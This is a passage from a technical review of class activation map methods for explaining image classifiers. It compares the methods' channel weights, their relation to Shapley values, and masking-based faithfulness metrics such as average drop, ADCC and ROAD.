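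Qiu and colleagues' own method, FG-CAM, computes channel weights only at the last convolutional layer. It then passes each position's importance down one layer at a time, dividing it among the positions below according to how much each contributed. When FG-CAM started from Grad-CAM's weights, the average drop was 18.7, 19.6 and 19.7 per cent on the three grids. A fine map can therefore be nearly as faithful on this test as a coarse one, and part of LayerCAM's decline must come from how it uses gradients.

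Noisy gradients only partly explain why channel weights fail in early layers. *Relevance CAM* also attributes Grad-CAM's failure to shattered gradients, and found its weights noisier and flatter in an intermediate layer of ResNet-50 than in the last one. In the paper's test on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average drop rose from 23.1 per cent at the last layer to 74.9 per cent at an early one. But Score-CAM's also rose, from 21.9 to 56.6 per cent, although it uses no gradients. Better channel weights helped. The paper's own method, which computes them without ordinary gradients, had an average drop of 39.0 per cent at the early layer.

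On VGG-16 they helped much less. At the layer with the 28 by 28 grid, the average drop was 72.3 per cent for *Relevance CAM*'s method and 85.4 for Grad-CAM. *Relevance CAM* concluded that VGG-16's intermediate layers are poor at extracting features specific to a class. LayerCAM's average drop of 27.3 per cent at the same depth suggests another explanation. Qiu and colleagues' test was somewhat easier, but Grad-CAM's drop was only 12.5 points lower in it, far too little to explain the 45-point gap between LayerCAM and *Relevance CAM*'s method. The channels at this depth may well respond to all kinds of objects, as *Relevance CAM* supposed, but a map can still be specific to a class if each position has its own weight.

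### Can channel weights be rescued?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, disputed that early layers need a separate weight for every position. They argued that Grad-CAM's early maps mix useful detail with noise, and that dropping negative and small gradients before averaging can remove the noise. To test this, they turned VGG-16 heatmaps into outlines of the objects in Pascal VOC. They scored each outline by its overlap with the marked object, which is the area the two share as a percentage of the total area they cover.

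Plain Grad-CAM scored 25.3 with the last stage, but only 14.0 with the fourth and 10.1 with the first. Merging all five stages gave the following results:

| Stages used | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM with clipping | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 25.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| All five | 21.6 | 26.9 | 30.8 |

LayerCAM's separate weights give it no advantage over clipped Grad-CAM when only the last stage is used, but an advantage of about 4 points when all five are. Clipping keeps the early stages from harming Grad-CAM's map, but adding those stages then improves its score by only 0.6 points. Also dropping the smallest fifth of the positive gradients raised the score to 28.3, still below LayerCAM's. On Pascal VOC, these results support Jiang and colleagues more than they support the objection.

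On a second dataset, photographs of defects on factory surfaces, the order reversed. With all five stages, clipped Grad-CAM scored 33.0 and LayerCAM 28.9. Dropping small gradients raised Grad-CAM's score to 35.4. A likely reason is that such surfaces are fairly plain. If most of the edges in the image belong to the defect, one weight for the whole edge channel does little harm, and averaging the gradients removes some of their noise.

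The results are about outlines, so they don't show which map is more faithful. Dong and colleagues also found that scores generally improved when they dropped up to about 40 per cent of the positive gradients, then fell as the object itself began to disappear.

### Which layers to merge

LayerCAM does not include a rule for choosing layers, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tried to supply one. A map has one value per grid position, so no weighting can show detail finer than the grid. They estimated that finer layers become worthwhile when the object covers fewer than about four positions, or about 2 per cent of the image on a 14 by 14 grid. The grid size changes at only a few points in a network, so neighbouring layers often share a grid, and merging them adds no resolution.

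They tested the rule with their own method, which, like LayerCAM, weights each position separately and merges layers. They used photographs from Pascal VOC, where most objects are large, and brain scans in which the tumours cover a few per cent of the image. They scored the maps with the pointing game, which measures the percentage of images in which the map's brightest point falls on the marked object. Merging layers raised the score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

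## When the methods agree, and what a correct weight would be

The widely used image classifiers ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have only global average pooling and one linear layer between the last channels and the class score. In networks like these, we can derive the weights of every method except Score-CAM with simple algebra and see exactly where those methods differ from the original class activation map (CAM).

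### The weights in a pooled network

Write $m_k$ for the mean activation of channel k and $w_k$ for its trained weight for the class. The class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k m_k + b$$

where b is a constant. With Z positions in each channel, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every one of them.

**Grad-CAM** averages Z equal gradients, which gives CAM's weight, $w_k$, up to a constant.

**LayerCAM** keeps only the positive weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)$.

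**Grad-CAM++** multiplies each clipped gradient by a coefficient of 1 / (2 + gradient × total activation). The gradient is $w_k/Z$ and the total activation is $Z m_k$, so their product is $w_k m_k$. Adding up the Z positions gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)}{2 + w_k m_k}$$

**Ablation-CAM** sets the channel to zero, which lowers the score by $w_k m_k$. Its practical form divides this drop by the original score, giving $w_k m_k / y^c$. Its slope form divides the drop by the channel's size instead. If size means the sum of the activations, $Z m_k$, the result is $w_k/Z$, and the map is CAM again. If size means the Euclidean norm, the map can differ from CAM, because a channel active at four times as many positions as another gets twice the Ablation-CAM weight, even when both have the same trained weight and equally strong activations.

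Take three channels with trained weights of 2, 1 and −1, mean activations of 0.5, 2 and 1, and b = 0. The class score is 2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score, $w_k m_k$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM weight | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| LayerCAM weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ weight | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ablation-CAM weight, practical form | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

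Each method multiplies these weights by the activations to produce its heatmap. Suppose each channel is uniformly active over its own area and the three areas are equally large. CAM and LayerCAM make the first area half as bright as the second, which matches the contributions of 1 and 2. Grad-CAM++ makes it 67 per cent as bright, and Ablation-CAM 12.5 per cent. Grad-CAM++ understates the difference between the contributions, while Ablation-CAM exaggerates it because it counts the strength of a channel twice. All the methods leave the third area dark.

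Score-CAM does not reduce to a formula of this kind. Wang and colleagues take the weight from the score of a masked image, which in a pooled network is

$$f^c(X \circ H^k) = \sum_j w_j\, m_j(X \circ H^k) + b$$

Here $m_j(X \circ H^k)$ is the mean activation of channel j when the network's input is the image X masked by $H^k$, the mask made from channel k. The trained weight of channel k appears in only one of the 2,048 terms in ResNet-50's sum. The other terms depend on how the other channels respond to the masked image, which the original activations don't determine.

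### Measurements on ResNet-50

Grad-CAM++ is not algebraically equivalent to Grad-CAM in networks without fully connected layers. Equal gradients prevent Grad-CAM++ from favouring one position in a channel over another, but its coefficients still differ between channels, and clipping removes the channels with negative weights. Desai and Ramaswamy thought the two methods were equivalent in such networks, so they left a comparison with Grad-CAM++ on ResNet and Inception out of their supplement.

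Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already measured a difference. They compared the methods by average drop, in per cent (lower is better):

| Network and photographs | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 20.11 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 | 9.72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36 | 28.90 | 1.46 |
| AlexNet, Pascal VOC | 45.82 | 29.16 | 16.66 |
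| VGG-16, Pascal VOC | 28.54 | 19.53 | 9.01 |
| ResNet-50, Pascal VOC | 20.86 | 16.19 | 4.67 |

The difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM is smallest on ResNet-50, but it does not disappear. Grad-CAM++ kept more of the model's confidence on 60.5 per cent of the ImageNet photographs and Grad-CAM kept more on the other 39.5 per cent, whereas identical maps would have tied.

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM were even closer. When Desai and Ramaswamy kept the top 20 per cent of the pixels, the average drop on ResNet-50 was 31.01 per cent for Ablation-CAM and 31.70 for Grad-CAM. Results were similar on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with the top 30 and 50 per cent. The gap was wider on AlexNet, which has several fully connected layers. With the top 20 per cent, the drop there was 76.38 per cent for Ablation-CAM and 80.65 for Grad-CAM.

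These near-ties do not show that the weights are nearly equal, because keeping the top 20 per cent uses only the order of the pixels. In the example with three separate areas, every method puts the areas in the same order. In the supplement to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Hyungsik Jung and Youngrock Oh used the map's full range of values as the mask and measured an average drop on ResNet-50 of 13.21 per cent for Ablation-CAM and 15.80 per cent for Grad-CAM, a larger difference than in the top-20-per-cent test.

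### Clipping does most of the work again

The algebra also implies that Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM should give almost the same map in a pooled network, because their weights differ only by the factor 1 / (2 + $w_k m_k$), which stays close to one half when thousands of channels share the score.

Huaiguang Cai's measurements in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* confirm this. Cai tested the layer just before pooling on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In six networks with ReLU-type activations (ResNet-18, -50, -101 and -152, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2), the average drops of Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM differed by at most 0.05 points. On ResNet-50 they were 14.27 and 14.26. Grad-CAM's average drop was lower in every network, by 0.15 to 1.13 points (it was 13.84 on ResNet-50), so clipping made the maps slightly worse on this measure.

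Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite order on ResNet-50, but Jung and Oh also found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of Grad-CAM++ on that network, at 15.80 against 16.35 on ImageNet, although Grad-CAM++ was ahead on Pascal VOC. In pooled networks, the difference between the two methods is so small that which one scores better depends on the test.

The choice of layer matters more. In ResNet-50, a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling, so the algebra does not hold for the convolution's direct output. When Cai used that output, the average drop rose to 16.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, 19.2 for LayerCAM and 21.5 for Grad-CAM++. The suggested layer for ResNet-50 in pytorch-grad-cam is the output of the last block, after the ReLU, where the algebra does hold.

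XGrad-CAM, a related method that weights each gradient by the activation at its position, must give the same result as Grad-CAM just before pooling, because all the gradients in a channel are the same there. Yet Jung and Oh report an average drop on ResNet-50 of 13.36 for XGrad-CAM and 15.80 for Grad-CAM. They may have used another layer or a different version of the formula, so their ResNet-50 figures are weaker evidence about the exact weights derived here.

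### Shapley values

Which weights are right depends on what a weight should measure. Jung and Oh proposed the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game.

In their version the channels are the players. Let v(S) be the class score when the channels in the set S keep their activations and all the others are zero. Start with every channel at zero and restore them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of channel k is the average amount by which the score rises when its turn comes, over all possible orders:

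$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the number of channels, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the channels in S come before k.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- A player that never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two players that always have the same effect get the same share.
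- The shares add up to the whole payoff, measured from the state with no players.
- If a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

In the earlier example of two redundant channels, removing either one lowered the output by only 0.018, while removing both lowered it by 0.50. With both removed, restoring channel a before b raises the output by 0.482, while restoring it after b raises the output by 0.018. The average is 0.25, and the same holds for b, so the two values add up to the 0.50 lost when both are removed.

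With two channels, a channel's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what the network loses without it. Ablation-CAM measures only the loss. Score-CAM measures something close to what the channel adds alone, but it isolates a region of the image instead of a channel. With more channels, the average also includes what the channel adds when only some of the others are present.

### LIFT-CAM's estimate

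VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, which form $2^{512}$ possible sets, too many to test. Jung and Oh instead sampled random orders of the channels. They treated the average over 10,000 orders as the true values, because repeating the sampling gave almost identical results. This takes about five million runs of the final layers for one photograph, so they also proposed a fast estimate, LIFT-CAM.

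LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares the network's actual state with a reference state, here the one with every channel at zero. At each nonlinear step, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the average slope between the two states. For the redundant channels, the input to the sigmoid rises from 0 to 8 and the output from 0.50 to 0.9997, an average slope of 0.0625. Each channel supplies 4 of the 8 units, so it gets 0.25, which is exactly its Shapley value.

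One backward pass gives such a contribution for every activation, and LIFT-CAM sums the contributions within each channel to get that channel's weight. The weights always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with all channels set to zero. In a pooled network they are exact Shapley values, because each channel contributes $w_k m_k$ regardless of the other channels' values. Ablation-CAM's weights then also equal the Shapley values, up to a common factor.

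In VGG-16 both are approximations. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* compares each method's weights with the sampled Shapley values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. The last two columns of the table give masking results, first the average drop and then the percentage fall in confidence when the mask hides the map's bright regions instead (higher is better).

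| Method | Similarity, ImageNet | Similarity, Pascal VOC | Average drop, Pascal VOC | Fall with bright regions hidden, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 25.5 | 19.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 30.7 | 17.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 17.2 | 15.9 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 17.5 | 14.1 |

Ablation-CAM does surprisingly well. Redundancy can make it miss a channel completely in an invented example, but among the channels with the largest values in VGG-16, it seems to distort the proportions only a little. Cosine similarity would not reveal whether ablation undercounts every channel by the same factor, but that wouldn't change the heatmap either.

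LIFT-CAM's estimate gets worse at layers further from the output, where the differences pass through more nonlinear steps. On ImageNet, its similarity fell from 0.980 at VGG-16's last convolutional layer to 0.924 one layer earlier and 0.879 two layers earlier.

Jung and Oh argued that better estimates of the Shapley values also produce more faithful maps. When they sampled 100 orders instead of one, the average drop on Pascal VOC improved from 22.9 to 16.7 per cent. Comparisons across methods support the claim when the test is how far the score falls with bright regions hidden, which puts the five methods in the same order as their similarity to Shapley values. Average drop gives a different order, with Score-CAM doing far better than Ablation-CAM even though its weights were the least similar to Shapley values.

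### A rate or a total

The comparison is also conceptually flawed because Grad-CAM's weights and Shapley values measure different quantities. In a pooled network, Grad-CAM's weight is the amount of score per unit of mean activation, and the Shapley value is that rate multiplied by the mean activation. In the three-channel example, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and −1, while CAM's weights are 2, 1 and −1. Their cosine similarity is only 0.83, although the average of CAM's map before the ReLU is exactly the class score. This mismatch probably also explains some of Grad-CAM's low similarity in VGG-16, and that part is weak evidence about its heatmaps.

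Jung and Oh chose totals because their model of the network has the same form as a class activation map:

$$g(a') = \alpha_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k a'_k$$

Here $a'_k$ is 1 if channel k is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\alpha_k$ is the channel's Shapley value. But the heatmap multiplies $\alpha_k$ by the channel's activations, not by 1 or 0. The activations are already part of the Shapley value, so LIFT-CAM counts them twice, as Ablation-CAM does. In the example, the weights add up to the score of 2, but the average of the map before the ReLU is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3.5.

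Dividing each Shapley value by the channel's total activation would correct this. The heatmap would then distribute each channel's value among its positions in proportion to their activations, and in a pooled network the result would be CAM. Jung and Oh's results show that their double-counted weights can do well on masking tests, but not that a region's brightness measures its contribution.

### ShapleyCAM

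Cai avoids the double counting by making positions the players instead of channels. Removing a player sets every channel to zero at that position, and the Shapley value of the position is the value in the heatmap. In a pooled network the class score is a sum over positions, so each position's Shapley value is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

This is the original class activation map divided by a constant. When the channels are the players, the Shapley values in the same network lead to Ablation-CAM's weights and a different map.

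In other networks Cai approximates the effect of removing positions. Assuming that the output changes along a straight line gives gradient times activation, added up over the channels, which is HiResCAM's formula. ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, also allows for curvature:

$$\phi_{ij} \approx \sum_k \Big[\frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(HA)^k_{ij}\Big] A^k_{ij}$$

U is the output to explain, H is its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and A is the list of all activations. The bracket estimates what the gradient would be if every activation were half as large. Halving makes sense because, averaged over all orders, half of the other positions are already present when a given position is added. ShapleyCAM then averages the bracket over each channel, as Grad-CAM does with gradients. A variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps the separate values.

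If we treat the two redundant activations as two positions, the gradient alone gives each a value of 0.0013. The correction raises this to 0.0067, still far below the true Shapley value of 0.25. The first and second derivatives are both tiny where the sigmoid is flat, so they contain little information about its steep part.

As with Grad-CAM++, the second derivatives of the class score are zero in a network built from ReLUs and linear layers. Cai's U is the class score plus the logarithm of the confidence, so only the logarithm contributes to the correction, and its contribution shrinks to zero as the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

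ShapleyCAM and Grad-CAM therefore perform almost the same on ResNet-50. Just before pooling, the average drop was 13.85 per cent for ShapleyCAM and 13.84 per cent for Grad-CAM. Cai gave more weight to three other measures, on which ShapleyCAM was ahead by 0.02 to 0.13 points. ShapleyCAM needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM, and took 40 minutes to process the 50,000 photographs, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

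### Is the Shapley value the right standard?

*Shap-CAM* (2022), another method based on Shapley values, criticised earlier channel weights for lacking a solid theoretical foundation. Shapley's four properties provide one, but they determine a unique answer only after someone has chosen the players, the output and what it means for a player to be absent. Channels and positions are both reasonable choices of player, and they give different maps for the same pooled network.

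The Shapley value also depends heavily on how the network behaves in states it never saw in training. In a random order, a channel's turn is equally likely to come at any point, so about half of the comparisons are made with more than half of the channels set to zero. Real photographs rarely, if ever, put a network in such a state. Ablation-CAM changes only one channel at a time, which keeps the network much closer to its normal operation.

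Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, note that many recent works focus on two limitations of Shapley values: the computation they require and what they can represent. The second limitation appears even with two channels. If one network outputs a + b capped at 1 and another outputs the smaller of a and b, the two scores used earlier, then every channel in both networks has a Shapley value of 0.5 when both activations are 1. Yet either channel is enough by itself in the first network, while both are necessary in the second. Ablating one channel lowers the score by 0 in the first network and by 1 in the second. Ablation is therefore the better measure of whether a network needs a channel, even though its effects do not add up to the score.

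## Testing faithfulness by masking the image

If a heatmap shows what a network used, the network should still recognise the object when only the bright areas are visible, and its confidence should fall when those areas are hidden. Most published evidence that one class activation method is more faithful than another comes from tests of this kind. They need no labels or human judges, only the network and a rule for hiding pixels. Papers use different rules, and some of these rules produce opposite rankings of the same methods.

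### Five scores

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced three of the usual scores along with Grad-CAM++. To compute them, they multiply each pixel of the image by the heatmap's value at that point. If the map is scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel where the map is 0.3 keeps 30 per cent of its strength. This is a soft mask, unlike a hard mask, which either keeps a pixel completely or removes it.

Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in the class for the full image i, and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image. Over N images,

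$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

A lower average drop is better. Increase in confidence, which other papers call average increase, is the percentage of images for which the model's confidence on the masked image, $O_i$, is higher than its confidence on the full image, $Y_i$. Win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's mask lowers confidence less than another's.

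These invented results for two maps, A and B, show how the scores work:

| Photograph | Confidence, full image | Masked with A | Masked with B | Drop with A | Drop with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 95% | 20% |

B does better on average drop, with 27.5 per cent against 32.5 for A. But A wins on three of the four photographs, a win rate of 75 per cent, and raises confidence on one, while B raises it on none. The fourth photograph causes the disagreement. Average drop is relative to the starting confidence, so a loss of 0.19 on that photograph counts as 95 per cent, while a loss of 0.40 on the first counts as only 50.

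The deletion and insertion scores come from the paper on RISE, an older method that covers images with random masks. Deletion removes pixels from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest. Its score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. If confidence stays at 0.9 until a tenth of the pixels are gone and then falls to zero, the score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so higher is better. Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, while average drop with a soft mask also depends on how bright the map is.

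### What the inventors reported

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used soft masks to measure the average drops given earlier, such as 36.84 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on ImageNet. In the same test, confidence rose on 17.05 per cent of the images with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42 per cent with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ had a win rate of 70.72 per cent.

The results on Pascal VOC were mixed. Grad-CAM++ again had the lower average drop, but confidence rose on 18.96 per cent of images, against 21.43 per cent for Grad-CAM. The gap in average drop was largest for a network that recognises sports in video clips. On 3,000 clips, the average drop was 59.79 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26 per cent for Grad-CAM.

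Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They also used VGG-16, but muted half of the pixels in each image. The average drop was 31.5 per cent for Score-CAM, 45.5 for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. With this masking, Grad-CAM++ led Grad-CAM by 2.3 points instead of 9.7, and it raised confidence slightly less often than Grad-CAM (18.9 per cent of images against 19.6).

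They also measured insertion and deletion, changing 1 per cent of the pixels at each step:

| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Score-CAM did best on both tests. This is stronger evidence for it than its average drop score, because its weights already come from a test much like average drop. Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on one test and lost to it on the other. The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

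### The dispute over area

A heatmap that covers more of the photograph leaves more of it unmasked, so the network's confidence usually falls less, whether or not the extra area mattered. Desai and Ramaswamy thought this explained Grad-CAM++'s good scores. In the supplement to *Ablation-CAM*, they compared the methods again with every map keeping the same number of pixels.

The order of the methods changed when VGG-16 saw only the top 30 per cent of pixels. The average drop was 38.85 per cent for Ablation-CAM, 43.36 for Grad-CAM and 60.01 for Grad-CAM++. The order was the same with the top 50 per cent. With the top 20 per cent, the drop was 41.52 for Ablation-CAM and 61.33 for Grad-CAM++. The class score before softmax also fell most with Grad-CAM++, so softmax did not cause its larger drop.

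On AlexNet, Grad-CAM++ did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. With the top 20 per cent of pixels, the drop was 78.16 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 80.65 per cent for Grad-CAM, a gap of 2.5 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found a gap of 20 points with soft masks.

Brightening a heatmap can improve its soft-mask score without adding any information. For example, replacing every value with its eighth root turns 0.25 into 0.84 and 0.01 into 0.56. The map ranks the regions exactly as before, but the network now receives most of the photograph, so the average drop will almost certainly improve.

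*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) measured how bright the maps are on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its measure, complexity, is in effect the average value of the map as a percentage of its maximum. On VGG-16, complexity was 15.65 for Grad-CAM, 20.27 for Score-CAM and 26.33 for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ let through about two thirds more of the image than Grad-CAM on VGG-16, and twice as much on ResNet-50. Positive-gradient clipping should have this effect, since no channel can then darken another.

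These figures support Desai and Ramaswamy's explanation for Grad-CAM++, but size can't explain all the results. On VGG-16, Score-CAM had darker maps than Grad-CAM++ but a lower average drop, at 26.13 per cent against 32.88.

### The check on map size in *Grad-CAM++*

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In a separate test, they kept the pixels of each image where the map was brightest, hid the rest and measured what share of the model's original confidence remained. They kept the same percentage of pixels in every image and repeated the test at a range of percentages. They reported that Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every percentage.

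This is the right kind of test because both methods show the network the same number of pixels, and the brightness of those pixels no longer matters. If the result is correct, area does not explain the whole advantage. But the paper presents the result only as a curve, without numerical values, and Desai and Ramaswamy got the opposite result from a very similar test on the same type of network.

A difference in averaging doesn't explain the conflict. Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged the remaining confidence, so a rise on one image could offset a fall on another, while average drop ignores rises. But counting rises would have made Grad-CAM++ look even worse in Desai and Ramaswamy's test. When the network was given the top 30 per cent of pixels, confidence rose on 13.26 per cent of images with Grad-CAM++ and on 24.42 per cent with Grad-CAM.

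Different software is a more likely reason, because several formulas go by the name Grad-CAM++ and some are numerically unstable. Neither paper gives enough detail to determine the cause.

Wang and colleagues' test falls between the two rules. They limited the number of positive pixels in each map but seem to have kept the map's own values for those pixels. If so, a brighter map still had an advantage, which would fit Grad-CAM++'s narrow lead. Lerma and Lucas also used soft masks in their comparison, where Grad-CAM++ and clipped Grad-CAM both beat Grad-CAM, so it is open to the same objection.

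### A map that keeps everything

Poppi and colleagues illustrated the objection with an extreme example, a map they called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except at the top-left position, where it is 0. The map is the same for every image, class and network, so it explains nothing, but masking an image with it leaves the image almost unchanged. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 per cent, and confidence rose on 45.51 per cent of the images. Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, had an average drop of 26.13 per cent, and confidence rose on 24.75 per cent of the images.

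Poppi and colleagues wrote that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both average drop and increase in confidence for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for average drop, but Score-CAM raised confidence more often than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

Fake-CAM's rate is close to one half because removing a corner changes the confidence only slightly, and the change is about as likely to be a rise as a fall. The score counts every rise equally, however small, so *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on enlarging a network's feature maps, also reports average gain, which measures how much confidence improves instead of how often.

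Hiding the bright regions instead of showing them doesn't solve the problem if the mask is soft. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, which repeats the warning about Fake-CAM, uses a score called average drop in deletion. The image is multiplied by one minus the map, and a larger fall in confidence gives a better score. Fake-CAM would hide everything except one corner and score almost perfectly. More generally, a brighter map scores better on both tests, because it shows more of the image when the bright regions are kept and hides more when they are removed.

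Deletion does rate Fake-CAM worse than the real methods. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 32.87, while every real method scored between 8.82 and 11.59 (Poppi and colleagues give the areas as percentages). Insertion was less reliable. Fake-CAM scored 35.70, close to Grad-CAM++'s 36.60 and far above Grad-CAM's 19.56, even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and the software adds them in an arbitrary order.

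On the other five networks, every real method beat Fake-CAM on insertion. Poppi and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16 may have been unusually poor, perhaps because of the software or the layer used. Their average drop of 66.42 per cent is also much worse than the 46.56 per cent that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported for the same method and network with the same kind of mask.

### ADCC, a combined score

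To penalise maps like Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined three measures into one score, ADCC:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}}$$

Coherency measures whether a map stays the same when the method runs again on the image masked by that map. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score that combines coherency with other measures is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low.

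For Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, coherency was 0.893, complexity 0.263 and average drop 0.329. Its ADCC is the harmonic mean of 0.893, 1 − 0.263 = 0.737 and 1 − 0.329 = 0.671, which is 0.756. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no average drop, but its complexity is 1, so its ADCC is practically zero.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.5 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
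| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

Score-CAM ranks first on four networks, and Grad-CAM ranks first on the two ResNeXt networks. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ has an average drop 20 points lower than Grad-CAM's, but the two methods score nearly the same when the metric also penalizes larger maps.

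ADCC scores small maps higher than large ones, which is wrong if the network used most of the picture, for example to recognise a beach. It also gives its three parts equal weight, an arbitrary choice that affects the ranking. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM has by far the highest (worst) average drop of the three methods but comes first only because its maps are small.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes another fake map that ADCC does not catch. HalfCAM has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. The network receives the whole photograph at reduced contrast, which usually lowers its confidence only slightly. If confidence falls by 10 per cent, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, about the same as real methods get on ResNet-50.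 In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks, HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

### Images the network has never seen

These tests share a problem with Score-CAM's weights. Confidence may fall because evidence is missing or because the masked image is unlike the network's training images. The scores described so far don't show which cause lowered the confidence.

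Desai and Ramaswamy's AlexNet results show how much this can matter. With Grad-CAM's maps, the average drop was 80.65 per cent when the network received the top 20 per cent of pixels, 81.32 with the top 30 and 80.42 with the top 50. If missing evidence had caused the drop, showing two and a half times as many pixels should have reduced it. Desai and Ramaswamy attributed the pattern to AlexNet's generally weaker performance. A more specific explanation is that AlexNet's confidence may drop sharply on any partly blank image, whichever part remains. In that case, we can infer little about Grad-CAM's and Grad-CAM++'s maps from the small gap between the two methods on AlexNet.

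One remedy is to retrain the network on masked images, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. In this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers remove the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training image, train a new network and measure how far its accuracy falls. Training a network for every method and every percentage of removed pixels takes a lot of computation, and the test measures the new network's accuracy, whereas the heatmaps explain the original network.

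The shape of the hole can also reveal the class. Suppose a method's maps for giraffes are always tall and narrow. If a uniform grey replaces the removed pixels, the new network can learn to recognise giraffes by the tall grey hole. Its accuracy stays high, so an accurate map looks like a bad one. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem as the masked image containing too much information about the mask.

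*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called ROAD (remove and debias). It fills each removed pixel with a mixture of its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the edges of the masked area blend into the surroundings. ROAD does this once for the most important pixels and once for the least important.

Domeniconi and colleagues combine the two results into a single score. They measure the network's confidence after removing the least important 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels, and again after removing the most important 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. At each level they subtract the second confidence from the first, then average the four differences. If confidence is 0.85 without the least important 20 per cent and 0.10 without the most important 20 per cent, the difference is 0.75. A map that ranks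 pixels at random scores about zero.

ROAD fills in the removed pixels well enough that it needs no retraining. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods with and without retraining, and the two rankings were nearly the same. Their correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first.

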